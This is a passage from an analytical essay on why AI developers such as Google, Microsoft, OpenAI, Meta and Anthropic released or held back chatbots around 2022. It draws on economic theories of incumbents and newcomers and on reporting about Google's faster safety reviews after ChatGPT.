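A large company might try to move early by letting a smaller partner take the reputational risk. ChatGPT seems to be an example. Microsoft had helped pay for it, but the chatbot carried only OpenAI's name, and critics mostly blamed OpenAI when it produced racist or false answers. If Microsoft had released the same chatbot, news articles would probably have mentioned Tay, its 2016 chatbot that posted racist tweets.

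But Microsoft does not seem to have planned to use OpenAI as a shield. Telecomlive's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), apparently drawing on the same Wall Street Journal story, says Microsoft had only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some Microsoft staff worried that ChatGPT would upstage the new Bing. They would hardly have worried if Microsoft had wanted OpenAI to go first. If Toner's testimony is right, OpenAI's outside directors received even less notice than Microsoft did.

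Microsoft also had less control over OpenAI at that point than it may have gained later. Fortune (2023), which saw documents about the January 2023 investment, described the deal as effectively giving Microsoft control until OpenAI repaid it.

Bing Chat fits even less well with the idea that OpenAI, as the smaller company, would take the risks. Microsoft put its own name on the product, and the press blamed Microsoft for the strange conversations. OpenAI asked for more care.

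Microsoft was willing to take this risk partly because it had more to gain from a release than Google did. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, pointed out that Microsoft sold workplace software, which language models could improve by drafting text or helping with code. The benefit to Google's search business was less clear. Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, was a small part of its business.

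ChatGPT came out first and got people used to chatbots that made mistakes. This helped Microsoft, but it also helped Google, which had no stake in OpenAI. The partnership with OpenAI gave Microsoft GPT-4, a frontier model it could offer to people on Bing's waiting list five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

### Why similar owners got different results

DeepMind and Meta's research group both belonged to large advertising companies with plenty of chips, so ownership alone cannot explain why DeepMind kept its chatbot closed and Meta put one online. Meta's management tolerated public experiments that stayed outside its main apps, and its researchers wanted to run them. At Google, which shared a parent company with DeepMind, the LaMDA team asked for a release and its managers refused. At DeepMind, the chief executive himself was reluctant to release its chatbot.

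Outside money affected DeepMind and OpenAI differently. Both needed a much larger company to pay for the chips that trained their largest models. But Google owned DeepMind outright and could keep funding research that earned nothing from the public. OpenAI still had large losses and needed to raise more money after Microsoft's investments, so it had a stronger reason to find users for its models.

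## Why did Anthropic hold Claude back in 2022?

Anthropic, like OpenAI, needed investors' money and had no older products to protect, yet it kept its first chatbot from the public throughout 2022. Its leaders say they feared setting off a race. The evidence supports this explanation fairly well, but Anthropic was also not ready to serve many users, and it did not publicly explain its decision until more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

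### What Anthropic had, and when

The earliest account found from Anthropic is *Core views on AI safety*, a strategy statement dated 8 March 2023, in which the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022.

Other accounts give slightly different dates. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has described a version that friends and family could use in March 2022 through Slack, a workplace messaging program. Tom Brown, another co-founder, dated a Slack version to the middle of the year, according to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with him. TIME reported that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer.

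These accounts can all be right if they describe successive versions, since a developer can show a chatbot to a few friends and then keep training it for months. The version Mann remembers may be the one Anthropic called its first, since March can count as spring. But no public record shows how the versions differed, and "finished" could refer either to the basic training or to the later training on human ratings. Spring is the better date for a first working model, because Anthropic gave that date within a year.

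Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, ten to twelve months after the spring of 2022, but did not open its own chatbot site to the public until July. That made the release lag 14 to 16 months, longer than ChatGPT's and shorter than LaMDA's. Fear of starting a race can explain only the six to nine months before ChatGPT opened, because any race had begun by then.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided to prioritize using [Claude] for safety research rather than public deployments". It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it tried to be careful even about demonstrating frontier abilities.

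Anthropic's reasoning was roughly that demonstrating a strong model shows rivals and investors what is possible, so they spend more and hurry, which leaves everyone less time to find out how to make the models safe. Anthropic thought it needed large models for its safety research, partly because some of its methods did not work on small ones. But it could do much of that research while keeping Claude private, and so avoid adding to the hurry. In doing so, it would miss the chance to learn how ordinary people use and misuse a chatbot, which OpenAI hoped to learn from ChatGPT.

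Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more dramatic account in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. NDTV reported that he said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an "arms race" and leave the company too little time to make its models safe. After another company released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. TIME also reported that Anthropic feared a race and wanted more safety testing.

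Amodei said the decision was "public" and "well documented". That was true by 2026, but the documents date from after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic, having launched late, had reason to say it could have launched early. There is little evidence from before November 2022. When the company was about a year old, its researchers warned in a paper that profit and prestige would push developers to deploy large models without knowing everything those models could do. This fits the later explanation, but it concerns the industry in general, not Claude.

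The writer Gwern Branwen says he talked to Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release, and understood that Anthropic would train frontier models but wait for somebody else to release one of similar strength before releasing its own. If he remembers correctly, the policy predates ChatGPT, so Anthropic did not invent it afterward as an excuse. However, he wrote this account only after a dispute about the policy had begun in 2024.

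An outsider considering applying for a job at Anthropic wrote *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* shortly before the company published its own statement. Staff told her that their leaders were cautious about deploying advanced systems and would give up profit if necessary, but also that Anthropic wanted to be one of the "top players", competitive with OpenAI and DeepMind. Their confidence in the leaders is not surprising, since they had chosen to work there. But their account shows that caution about releases was part of how Anthropic's staff understood the company by early 2023.

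According to Summify's automated summary of Brown's interview, Anthropic held Claude back partly because it was unsure how the chatbot would affect society and partly, more practically, because its systems for serving users were underdeveloped. Automated summaries can easily distort what someone said, but the timing supports this one. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic no longer had to worry about starting a race, yet it still took three and a half months to launch Claude and more than seven months to open its chatbot site. It had also only recently begun hiring a product team, according to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*.

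Anthropic probably did not have enough servers to release Claude to millions of people in the summer of 2022. But it could have admitted a limited number of users, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Its fear of a race better explains why it chose not to, since a shortage of servers would not have prevented a limited release.

### What the delay gained and cost

Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. His estimate is about right if Anthropic could have released Claude to the public between the end of spring and the end of summer, three to six months before ChatGPT.

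But his estimate also assumes that Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Meta opened a chatbot to the public in August 2022 and Character.AI did so in September, and neither started a rush. Claude may have been a better chatbot than theirs, but few people had heard of Anthropic, and it could not have served a very large audience. "A few months" therefore looks more like the most the world could have gained than the most likely amount.

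Amodei also called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". This also depends on how popular Claude would have been in 2022. The more popular it would have been, the more Anthropic gave up by waiting, and the more the world benefited from a delayed race. Summify's account of Brown's interview slightly supports the view that Claude would have found only a modest audience, since Brown thought Anthropic's products clearly met a demand only with the much later Claude 3.5, which was good at programming. But this is weak evidence about what a first chatbot could have done, because Claude 3.5 was released into a different market with stronger competitors.

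Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI's own staff expected no more than 100,000 users in ChatGPT's first week. Anthropic therefore probably expected to lose less by holding Claude back than it now appears to have lost, though it still gave up the publicity and investment a launch might have brought.

### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used the delay as a case study in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

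They wanted to know how outsiders can tell whether a government or company is sincere about AI. A promise to be careful tells outsiders little, because careless companies can make it too. An expensive act tells them more, since a company that cared only about profit would be unwilling to pay for it. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and distinguishes four ways of sending one:

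- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and would be embarrassed to break it.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender commits itself to paying in the future, as with continuing checks on an AI system.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but may recover the money later, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

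Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the Claude delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue and was not trying to win it back through a larger market share. They argued that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and showed that the company wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

Toner was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee. Axios (2023) described the report as one source of tension between the board and Altman. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a New Yorker account, based on an unnamed source, in which Altman tried to force her off the board after they argued about the report. She had little to gain at OpenAI by praising Anthropic, which makes her opinion more credible, but the report contains no new evidence about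 what happened inside Anthropic in 2022.

The delay would have made a poor signal because hardly anyone knew about it. Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it had a working chatbot and was holding it back, so to most outsiders it looked like a company without one. The delay could not have reassured rivals who did not know about it or set an example for them.

Anthropic described the delay in March 2023. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper on how developers show good intentions, considers how difficult a signal is to send without doing what it stands for. This one is easy to send, because any company that releases late can claim that it had a product earlier. Several accounts agree that Claude existed, so Anthropic's claim is probably true, but most of them come from the company's founders.

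The delay also fits CSET's definition rather loosely. Anthropic gave something up by waiting, but it had made no public promise to wait, so it could have released Claude at any time without embarrassment or other penalty. The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted than of any constraint on them.

Making the delay public would have caused a different problem, because Anthropic would have had to reveal that it had a strong chatbot, the kind of news it thought would make others hurry. After OpenAI announced GPT-2 and held it back, students soon copied it. CSET acknowledges that openness can conflict with security, and suggests considering how to reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic could have told OpenAI privately that it had no plans to launch, but OpenAI would have had to take a competitor's word for it. According to the University of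 Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic did publicly hold back a model in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a 244-page safety document for it.

### Whether word of Claude hurried OpenAI

Some people in the industry heard about Claude in 2022, and this may have had the opposite effect from the one Anthropic wanted. Anthropic was holding Claude back, but a rumour made it look like a competitor about to launch and reportedly hurried OpenAI.

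Karen Hao's report of that rumour does not establish that anyone at OpenAI had used or seen Claude. One participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 statement made that stronger claim as a guess, suggesting that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. He gave this only about a 30% chance, though he thought it likelier than any other single explanation. No public evidence of such a demonstration has appeared.

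The guess also fits badly with ChatGPT's reported timeline. According to Fortune, OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, around or before the time Anthropic was training the first Claude, so Claude is unlikely to have given OpenAI the idea. It could still have affected the launch date, which is all that Hao's report implies.

Amodei said in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He may have meant those companies' own models, or language models in general, so the remark does not show what OpenAI knew about Claude.

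Others in the online discussion defended Anthropic by arguing that the more a developer reveals, the more it speeds up its rivals. A completely secret model has the least effect, followed by one that rivals hear about, then publicity and demonstrations, and finally a public release. On this view, Anthropic deserves credit for stopping well short of a release, even if word got out, and OpenAI is responsible for its own decision to launch.

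This is a fair defence of Anthropic's intentions, since restraint can be sincere and still fail. It is a weaker defence of the larger plan to build frontier models while trying not to encourage a race. If rivals react to rumours, a developer can add to the pressure on them just by training a strong model that people talk about. Anthropic accepted this risk because it thought safety research needed such models. The critics in the discussion were not convinced that the research justified the risk.

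### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

The 2022 decision later became part of a dispute about whether Anthropic had promised never to lead. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Branwen had much the same impression after his conversation in October 2022. A critic of the company later reported that a second early investor had also understood it this way.

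Several Anthropic employees have disagreed, privately or in online discussions. Some said it described the company's priorities at the time but was never an explicit commitment. Another, who had known many people in the field since before Anthropic existed, said he had barely heard of the idea until 2024, though an unnamed colleague reportedly remembered it as widespread in 2022. Some outside observers doubted that any company could have raised billions of dollars by promising to sell the second-best product.

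No public document contains the promise. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that its safety research must not fall far behind the frontier. It planned to make public commitments about safety standards for very capable models, not about its position relative to other developers. It also explained Claude's release only vaguely, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become "smaller", which could mean that Claude was still slightly ahead when Anthropic began to deploy it.

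Moskovitz and Branwen dealt with Amodei separately and understood him in nearly the same way, so he probably described a policy of letting others release first. Recollections can't establish whether he presented it as a plan or a promise. The difference matters most to people who invested or took jobs because they believed it was a promise.

Anthropic's first releases were consistent with such a policy. It launched Claude after ChatGPT, and Claude 2, released later in 2023, was weaker overall than GPT-4. This changed with Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic presented the largest version, Opus, as an advance on the best models available, and said it planned frequent updates. It has continued to compete for the lead since. In June 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #173* that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best available model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

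These releases show that Anthropic no longer waits for others to go first, but that doesn't mean it was insincere in 2022. A company that wants to avoid starting a race has less reason to hold back once the race is under way, which is how Amodei explained releasing the first Claude. Staff had also argued by early 2023 that OpenAI was already moving as fast as it could, so another competitor would not speed it up and might draw away some of its customers and investors.

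But this reasoning supports catching up with rivals better than overtaking them. If a strong release in 2022 would have made OpenAI hurry, a stronger one in 2024 could have done so too. Money probably explains the change better. Anthropic wanted to study the most capable models, the cost of training them kept rising, and investors and customers had more reason to pay for a leading model than for one deliberately kept behind. In 2022 it could keep Claude in Slack because it was still a small research company with few customers.

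Anthropic has not publicly explained when or why it gave up the approach that Moskovitz and Branwen described. In its early 2026 policy, it promises to hold back a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

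## Why would a small company release before a large one?

A small company usually has less to lose from a release. It may have no older products that could lose sales to the new one, and a scandal can't cost it more than the company is worth. An established firm has to weigh both risks, but it may also want to release first to keep a newcomer from taking its customers. Economists have argued since the 1960s about which of these motives is stronger. Their theories explain Google's change of course after ChatGPT fairly well, but they don't explain why Anthropic waited.

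### A firm that competes with itself

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked who gains more from finding a cheaper way to make an existing product. He compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses the method to an industry of many competing firms. The inventor had no profit from the old method, so all the royalties are a gain. The monopolist was already making money and has to subtract what it would have earned anyway:

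monopolist's gain = profit with the new method − profit with the old method

The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

Suppose a product costs $60 to make and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $10, the best price falls to $55 and the profit rises to $2,025, so the monopolist gains $1,625. An inventor licensing the method to competing firms could collect the whole $2,025 in royalties, because nobody using the old method could match a price of $55. The monopolist gains $400 less than the inventor because it was already earning $400 before the invention.

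The monopolist also gains less from a small improvement. If the cost falls only to $50, the monopolist's profit rises by $225, while the inventor can charge a $10 royalty on 40 units and earn $400. Arrow proved that the inventor gains more from a cost saving of any size.

However, Arrow assumed that "only the monopoly itself can invent", so his monopolist has no reason to fear newcomers. Google had no such protection. Arrow was also writing about cheaper production, and a chatbot is a new product. This difference matters because, as Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, a firm that sells both the old product and the new one can offer each to the customers who value it most, and may earn more than a newcomer with only the new one. Gilbert concludes that the newcomer is more likely to have the stronger incentive to innovate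 if the new product makes the old one obsolete, which ChatGPT did not do to search.

*Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical paper, gives a condition that is easier to apply: a monopolist gains more than a newcomer only if the new product is of higher quality than the old. For looking up facts, the chatbots of 2022 were worse than a search engine, so the newcomer would still have had more to gain. But people also used ChatGPT to write letters and computer programs, which a search engine could not do, so it is hard to rank the two products on a single scale of quality.

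### Why a threatened firm might move first

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion from Arrow by letting a newcomer compete for the invention. In their model, as Gilbert describes it, a monopolist and a newcomer both spend money on research, and whichever spends more is certain to get the patent. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 if it keeps the market to itself. If the newcomer wins, the monopolist earns 35 and the newcomer 25. The newcomer would then spend at most 25 to win, but the monopolist would spend up to 65 to avoid losing. More generally, the monopolist can outbid the newcomer whenever two competing firms would earn less in total than one monopolist.

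Unlike a patent, a chatbot release does not keep competitors out. If Google had opened LaMDA to the public in 2021, OpenAI could still have opened ChatGPT a year later. So this reasoning does not show that Google should have released first, even though it had the more valuable business to defend. Gilbert notes that the result depends on the newcomer having no other way into the market.

Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed a further limit to pre-emption: if firms can sell their patent rights, a newcomer that is better at developing the technology always wins the race. Pre-emption seems to be profitable in some industries. Ceccagnoli found that established firms facing a threat of entry earned more from their research when they patented substitutes for existing technologies before rivals could. This is good evidence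 about patents, but we can learn little from it about a market that anyone with a model and enough chips can enter.

Jennifer Reinganum challenged the assumption that the biggest spender is certain to win in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a 1982 working paper published in a journal the following year. In her model, spending more on research only improves a firm's chance of making the discovery first. She concluded that the established firm invests less than the challenger and usually loses the patent.

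In a simplified example with invented numbers, an established firm earns 10 a year from a product, and a discovery would make that product worthless but earn its owner 15 a year. A newcomer that makes the discovery gains 15. The established firm gains only 5 if no rival was close to making it, because it gives up the 10 it already earns. If a rival was otherwise certain to make the discovery, the firm would have lost that 10 anyway, so it gains the full 15. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that a rival would succeed, its expected gain is 10, which is still less than the newcomer's.

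Reinganum's result is most reliable when the discovery makes the old product obsolete. Gilbert reports that if the old product remains a close substitute, one can easily construct examples where the established firm invests more than twice as much as the newcomer. Search remained a substitute for many uses of a chatbot, so one cannot determine from theory alone which company should have released first.

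These models also concern research spending, whereas Google had already built LaMDA. Google was instead uncertain whether people would want a chatbot and whether a rival would release one. But the effect is similar, because a company has less reason to give up existing profits when a threat may never arrive than when it is certain.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate why established firms innovated less than newcomers. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals, but the fear of replacing their own sales explained at least 57% of the gap. The estimate depends on a model of how the firms made decisions, and the market for disk drives differs from the market for chatbots. Still, it shows that the replacement effect can outweigh the motive to move first.

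### Having little to lose

Lawyers call people or companies "judgment proof" if they cannot pay for all the harm a court holds them liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 can lose only that much, so they treat a $100,000 accident as if it were a $30,000 one.

In Shavell's model, a company can take more care, at a cost x, to reduce the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

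x + p(x) × L

A company whose assets A are smaller than L, and which has to pay for any accident it causes, minimises a smaller sum, assuming it cares only about its average result:

x + p(x) × A

A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none. It may also start activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

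Insurance may not solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A negligence rule works better, since a company can escape liability by taking proper care, but courts would first need to decide what proper care is, which is difficult for a new kind of product. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses exceptions to this result, in which such companies are too careful, but argues that these cannot occur if the precautions only make accidents less severe but not less likely.

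Shavell's argument suggests that a start-up would release a riskier chatbot than Google would, because it could lose no more than its own assets. However, Google's executives talked mainly about damage to their own company's reputation, while Shavell was concerned with harm to other people. A small company is right to worry less than a large one if a bad chatbot damages only its maker, but if the chatbot also harms the public, the small company ignores part of that harm. A start-up's willingness to release first therefore does not show that the release was worth the risk for everyone else.

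### Customers who want something else

The business scholar Clayton Christensen gave a different reason why successful firms wait. For the first chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he studied every disk drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994. When a new technology improved drives in ways their customers already valued, the established firms always led, even if the technology was expensive and difficult to develop. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on one such improvement, a new kind of recording head.

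The established firms failed when a new product was simpler but worse by their customers' standards. In 1981, minicomputer makers used 8-inch drives that typically held 60 megabytes. The new 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes, took about five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. But they were smaller, lighter and cheaper per drive, which suited the new desktop computers. Firms that listened to their best customers had little reason to make them. Christensen called such products disruptive.

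Google's use of the Transformer fits this pattern. The company quickly adopted it to improve search, which its users already valued, but did not release a chatbot. The first ChatGPT was poor by the usual standards of search, but people valued it for other kinds of work. It had no access to the internet and, as TheWrap noted, no information about events after 2021.

But not every successful newcomer is disruptive in this sense. In *What is disruptive innovation* (2015), Christensen argued that disruption has to start with undemanding customers or in a new market, so Uber's taxi service did not qualify. ChatGPT arguably created a new market for writing help, but people also asked it questions that they would otherwise have typed into Google. And unlike the small disk drives, which were simple products made of standard parts, ChatGPT needed a very large model and scarce chips.

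People often confuse Christensen's explanation with Arrow's. Christensen describes managers who neglect a product because their customers don't seem to want it. Under Arrow's replacement effect, a monopolist holds back a product because customers might want it instead of the old one. In December 2022, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, cited *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen's book, to explain Google's caution. But the reason he gave, that a direct answer might reduce people's need to "click around the web", was the replacement effect. Google's surprise at the demand for ChatGPT suggests that Christensen's explanation was at least partly right.

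### A worked release decision

This example, with invented numbers, combines the replacement effect with the risk of a scandal. An established company has a search business worth 100. A chatbot would earn it 10 but take 8 from search. The chatbot would also carry a 5% risk of a scandal that destroys the company's value, an expected loss of 5. A newcomer worth 10 has no search business to lose, and the same 5% risk gives it an expected loss of only 0.5.

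| Situation | Company | Value of releasing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has released | Incumbent | 10 − 8 − 5 = −3 | 0 | Wait |
| Nobody has released | Newcomer | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 0 | Release |
| Newcomer has released | Incumbent | 5 − 8 − 2 = −5 | −8 | Release |

Once the newcomer has released its chatbot, the incumbent loses 8 from search whether or not it releases its own. If it releases one, it earns 5 from a market that it now has to share. The expected cost of a scandal falls to 2, because the newcomer has got the public used to chatbots' mistakes. The incumbent is worse off than before either way, but it loses 5 in total if it releases and 8 if it waits.

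Neither worry alone would have been enough to hold the incumbent back at the start. Without the risk of a scandal, the release would have been worth 2, and without the loss to search, it would have been worth 5. This depends on the numbers, since a scandal risk above 10% would make the incumbent wait even if the chatbot took nothing from search.

After the newcomer's release, the loss to search no longer affects the decision, because it is the same either way. The incumbent only has to compare the value of its share of the chatbot market with the remaining risk of a scandal. If that risk still lowered the payoff by 5, releasing and waiting would both be worth −8. So in this example, releasing is better only because another company's chatbot has already made the mistakes, which reduced the risk.

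An incumbent that expected the newcomer might do better by releasing first, but only if this kept the newcomer out. It would then lose 3, instead of the 5 it would lose by waiting and following. Since the newcomer might never arrive, going first would be the better choice only if the incumbent thought the chance of entry was above 60%. If the newcomer would release anyway, an incumbent that went first would share the market and still take the full risk of being first, for a total of 5 − 8 − 5 = −8. It should then wait, even if it is certain that the newcomer will release. Google was probably closer to the second case, because it had no way to keep OpenAI out.

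### How well the theory fits the cases

Google's behaviour matches the example closely. It held LaMDA back for years, then released Bard, despite its faults, after ChatGPT came out. TheWrap had forecast this in ChatGPT's first days, so the explanation does not rest on hindsight alone. But this does not show whether Google worried more about its reputation or its advertising.

Character.AI is a better test, because its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had first tried to get Google to release a chatbot. They wanted a release at both companies and had much the same knowledge, but the decision-makers changed, and so did what the company had to lose. This is only one case, though it is hard to explain by differences in beliefs or talent.

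OpenAI also fits, even though its staff expected a modest audience, because a company with little at stake can try something it has only modest hopes for. If everyone had expected a chatbot to earn only 1 and to take 0.8 from search, the newcomer would still have gained 0.5 by releasing it, while the incumbent would have lost 4.8.

Unlike an ordinary start-up, however, OpenAI had Microsoft's money and chips. Without such a partner, a small company might have the incentive to release a chatbot but not the means to serve many people. The partner can also have a lot to lose, which makes the difference between small and large companies less clear.

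Although Meta was large, it opened both BlenderBot 3 and Galactica to the public before ChatGPT came out. This contradicts the simple claim that large companies wait, but it is consistent with the replacement effect. People use Facebook and Instagram mainly to see what others post, so a chatbot would have taken little from Meta's advertising. The incumbent in the example would also release if it had no existing sales to lose. Microsoft was in a similar position because its search engine was a small part of its business. Meta fits the argument about exposure less well because it had a reputation to protect, though it limited the risk by keeping its experiments out of its main apps.

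Anthropic is the clearest exception. It was small, had no older products and had a working chatbot, so according to the example it should have released Claude in 2022. To explain why it waited, we have to add a factor that would not be in its accounts, which is its founders' belief that a release would start a dangerous race. In the example, the founders would have had to put the harm from such a race above 9.5.

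Adding founders' beliefs to the theory makes it easier to fit to any case. We can explain an early release by saying the founders were not worried, and a delay by saying they were. This explanation is useful only if there is evidence of what they believed before the decision, and there is little for Anthropic. Foresight causes a similar problem, because a company that ignores a threat may have misjudged it or may have decided it could catch up later.

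The theory still predicts something if we replace size with how much of a company's revenue the new product would displace and how much a scandal would harm the company. Outsiders can roughly estimate both in advance. The theory then predicts that a company with a lot at risk on both counts will not be the first to offer the public a rival to its own main product, but will follow quickly once another company succeeds with one, even accepting faults that it had previously treated as reasons to wait. If a search company had opened a full chatbot to everyone in 2021, with no rival in sight, that would have counted against the theory. The theory is less useful for predicting which small company will go first, because OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic all had little existing business to lose.

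## Did ChatGPT's release start a race among developers?

ChatGPT made Google move much faster and accept risks it had previously refused. It had less effect on Microsoft, which was already building its own chatbot, and probably little on GPT-4's release date. It is harder to tell whether developers also became less careful, because some of the changes began before ChatGPT and others came years later.

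### From the "code red" to Bard

On a Friday in December 2022, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four of his employees to redo the slides they had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting about product safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the whole company's agenda had changed in nine days. This is consistent with the timing of ChatGPT's release, which was nine days before Friday 9 December.

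Later that month, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google reassigned teams, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to develop AI products before its conference in May. Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation. Later reports said that Pichai had declared the code red. Fortune (2023) noted that he denied using the phrase but did not deny that the code red had happened. The Decoder, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the order required Google to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users.

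Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Tercek recounts in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. LLaMA, GPT-4, Claude and Ernie Bot came out before Bard opened to people on its waiting list on 21 March. In April, Google merged Brain and DeepMind.

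### What was already planned

A large model takes many months to build, so launches close together do not prove that one caused the others. The table compares four launches with work done before ChatGPT's release.

| Launch | Work before ChatGPT | Probable effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Company-wide push from summer 2022, public test in India by November | May have hurried the launch |
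| GPT-4, March 2023 | Training finished in August 2022, outside testing under way | Little effect on the date |
| Claude, March 2023 | First version trained in spring 2022, then held back | Removed a reason to wait |
| Bard, March 2023 | LaMDA shown in May 2021, small trial from August 2022 | Large |

Microsoft's plans are the best documented. In the summer of 2022, Nadella asked OpenAI's newest model to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English letters. He was so impressed that he pushed every product team to adopt AI. This account comes from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article republished by Communications Today.

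Google also had more AI products under way before ChatGPT than the phrase "code red" suggests. Its Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, according to slides described in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished. The council reviewed an image generator, a wallpaper maker for phones, a tool for viewing shoes in 3D and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app Google had used for its limited trial of LaMDA. Google is unlikely to have thought of all these in two weeks, so the reports that it would unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023 overstate how much ChatGPT added to its plans.

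But a third Test Kitchen was very different from a chatbot for everyone. Lemoine, the engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), but the slides suggest Google was still thinking in terms of experiments. Bard is therefore the clearest case of a release that ChatGPT brought forward.

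Baidu's case is harder to judge because there is no comparable account of what it had planned before ChatGPT. It had trained a large model in 2021. In February 2023 it joined Google and Microsoft in promoting new AI for search, according to *Search War!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Later in 2023, New York Times reporters interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers about that year. They wrote that the big companies were all developing similar technology, but that fear of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had slowed them. After ChatGPT, they wrote, "none of that mattered as much" (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). These companies had already built much of the technology, so ChatGPT mainly changed what they were willing to release.

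### Whether developers became less careful

The strongest evidence of reduced care comes from Google. The slides described a faster review process called the "Green Lane", in which Google pressed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects sooner. Google also planned to let product teams conduct some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It still prioritized accuracy and safety for the chatbot in search, but for other products it aimed only to curb hateful or false output, not to prevent it altogether. Google's own analysis had found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual and violent text.

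Walker then told the review council that releasing AI was "the company priority", according to a recording of Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting and ran the team that assessed the risks of new products. She said some executives replied that they would maintain their safety standards.

In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai did not dispute the removal, but said the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch Bard because it was an experiment. She also said she had added some risks to the document.

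Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had overruled the assessment. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* relays Bloomberg's account of an internal message from February, seen by almost 7,000 people, that asked Google not to launch Bard. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders had made the decision with her and approved only a limited launch with extra safeguards. Bloomberg's sources also said Google had told ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI tools. 9to5Google noted Google's reply that it was still investing in its ethics teams.

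A former employee gave a harsher account in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, claiming that Google stopped caring about bias and fairness and tried to prevent only the worst outputs. This person is anonymous and angry, so the slides and Gennai's recording are better evidence. They show that Google lowered its standards but did not abandon them.

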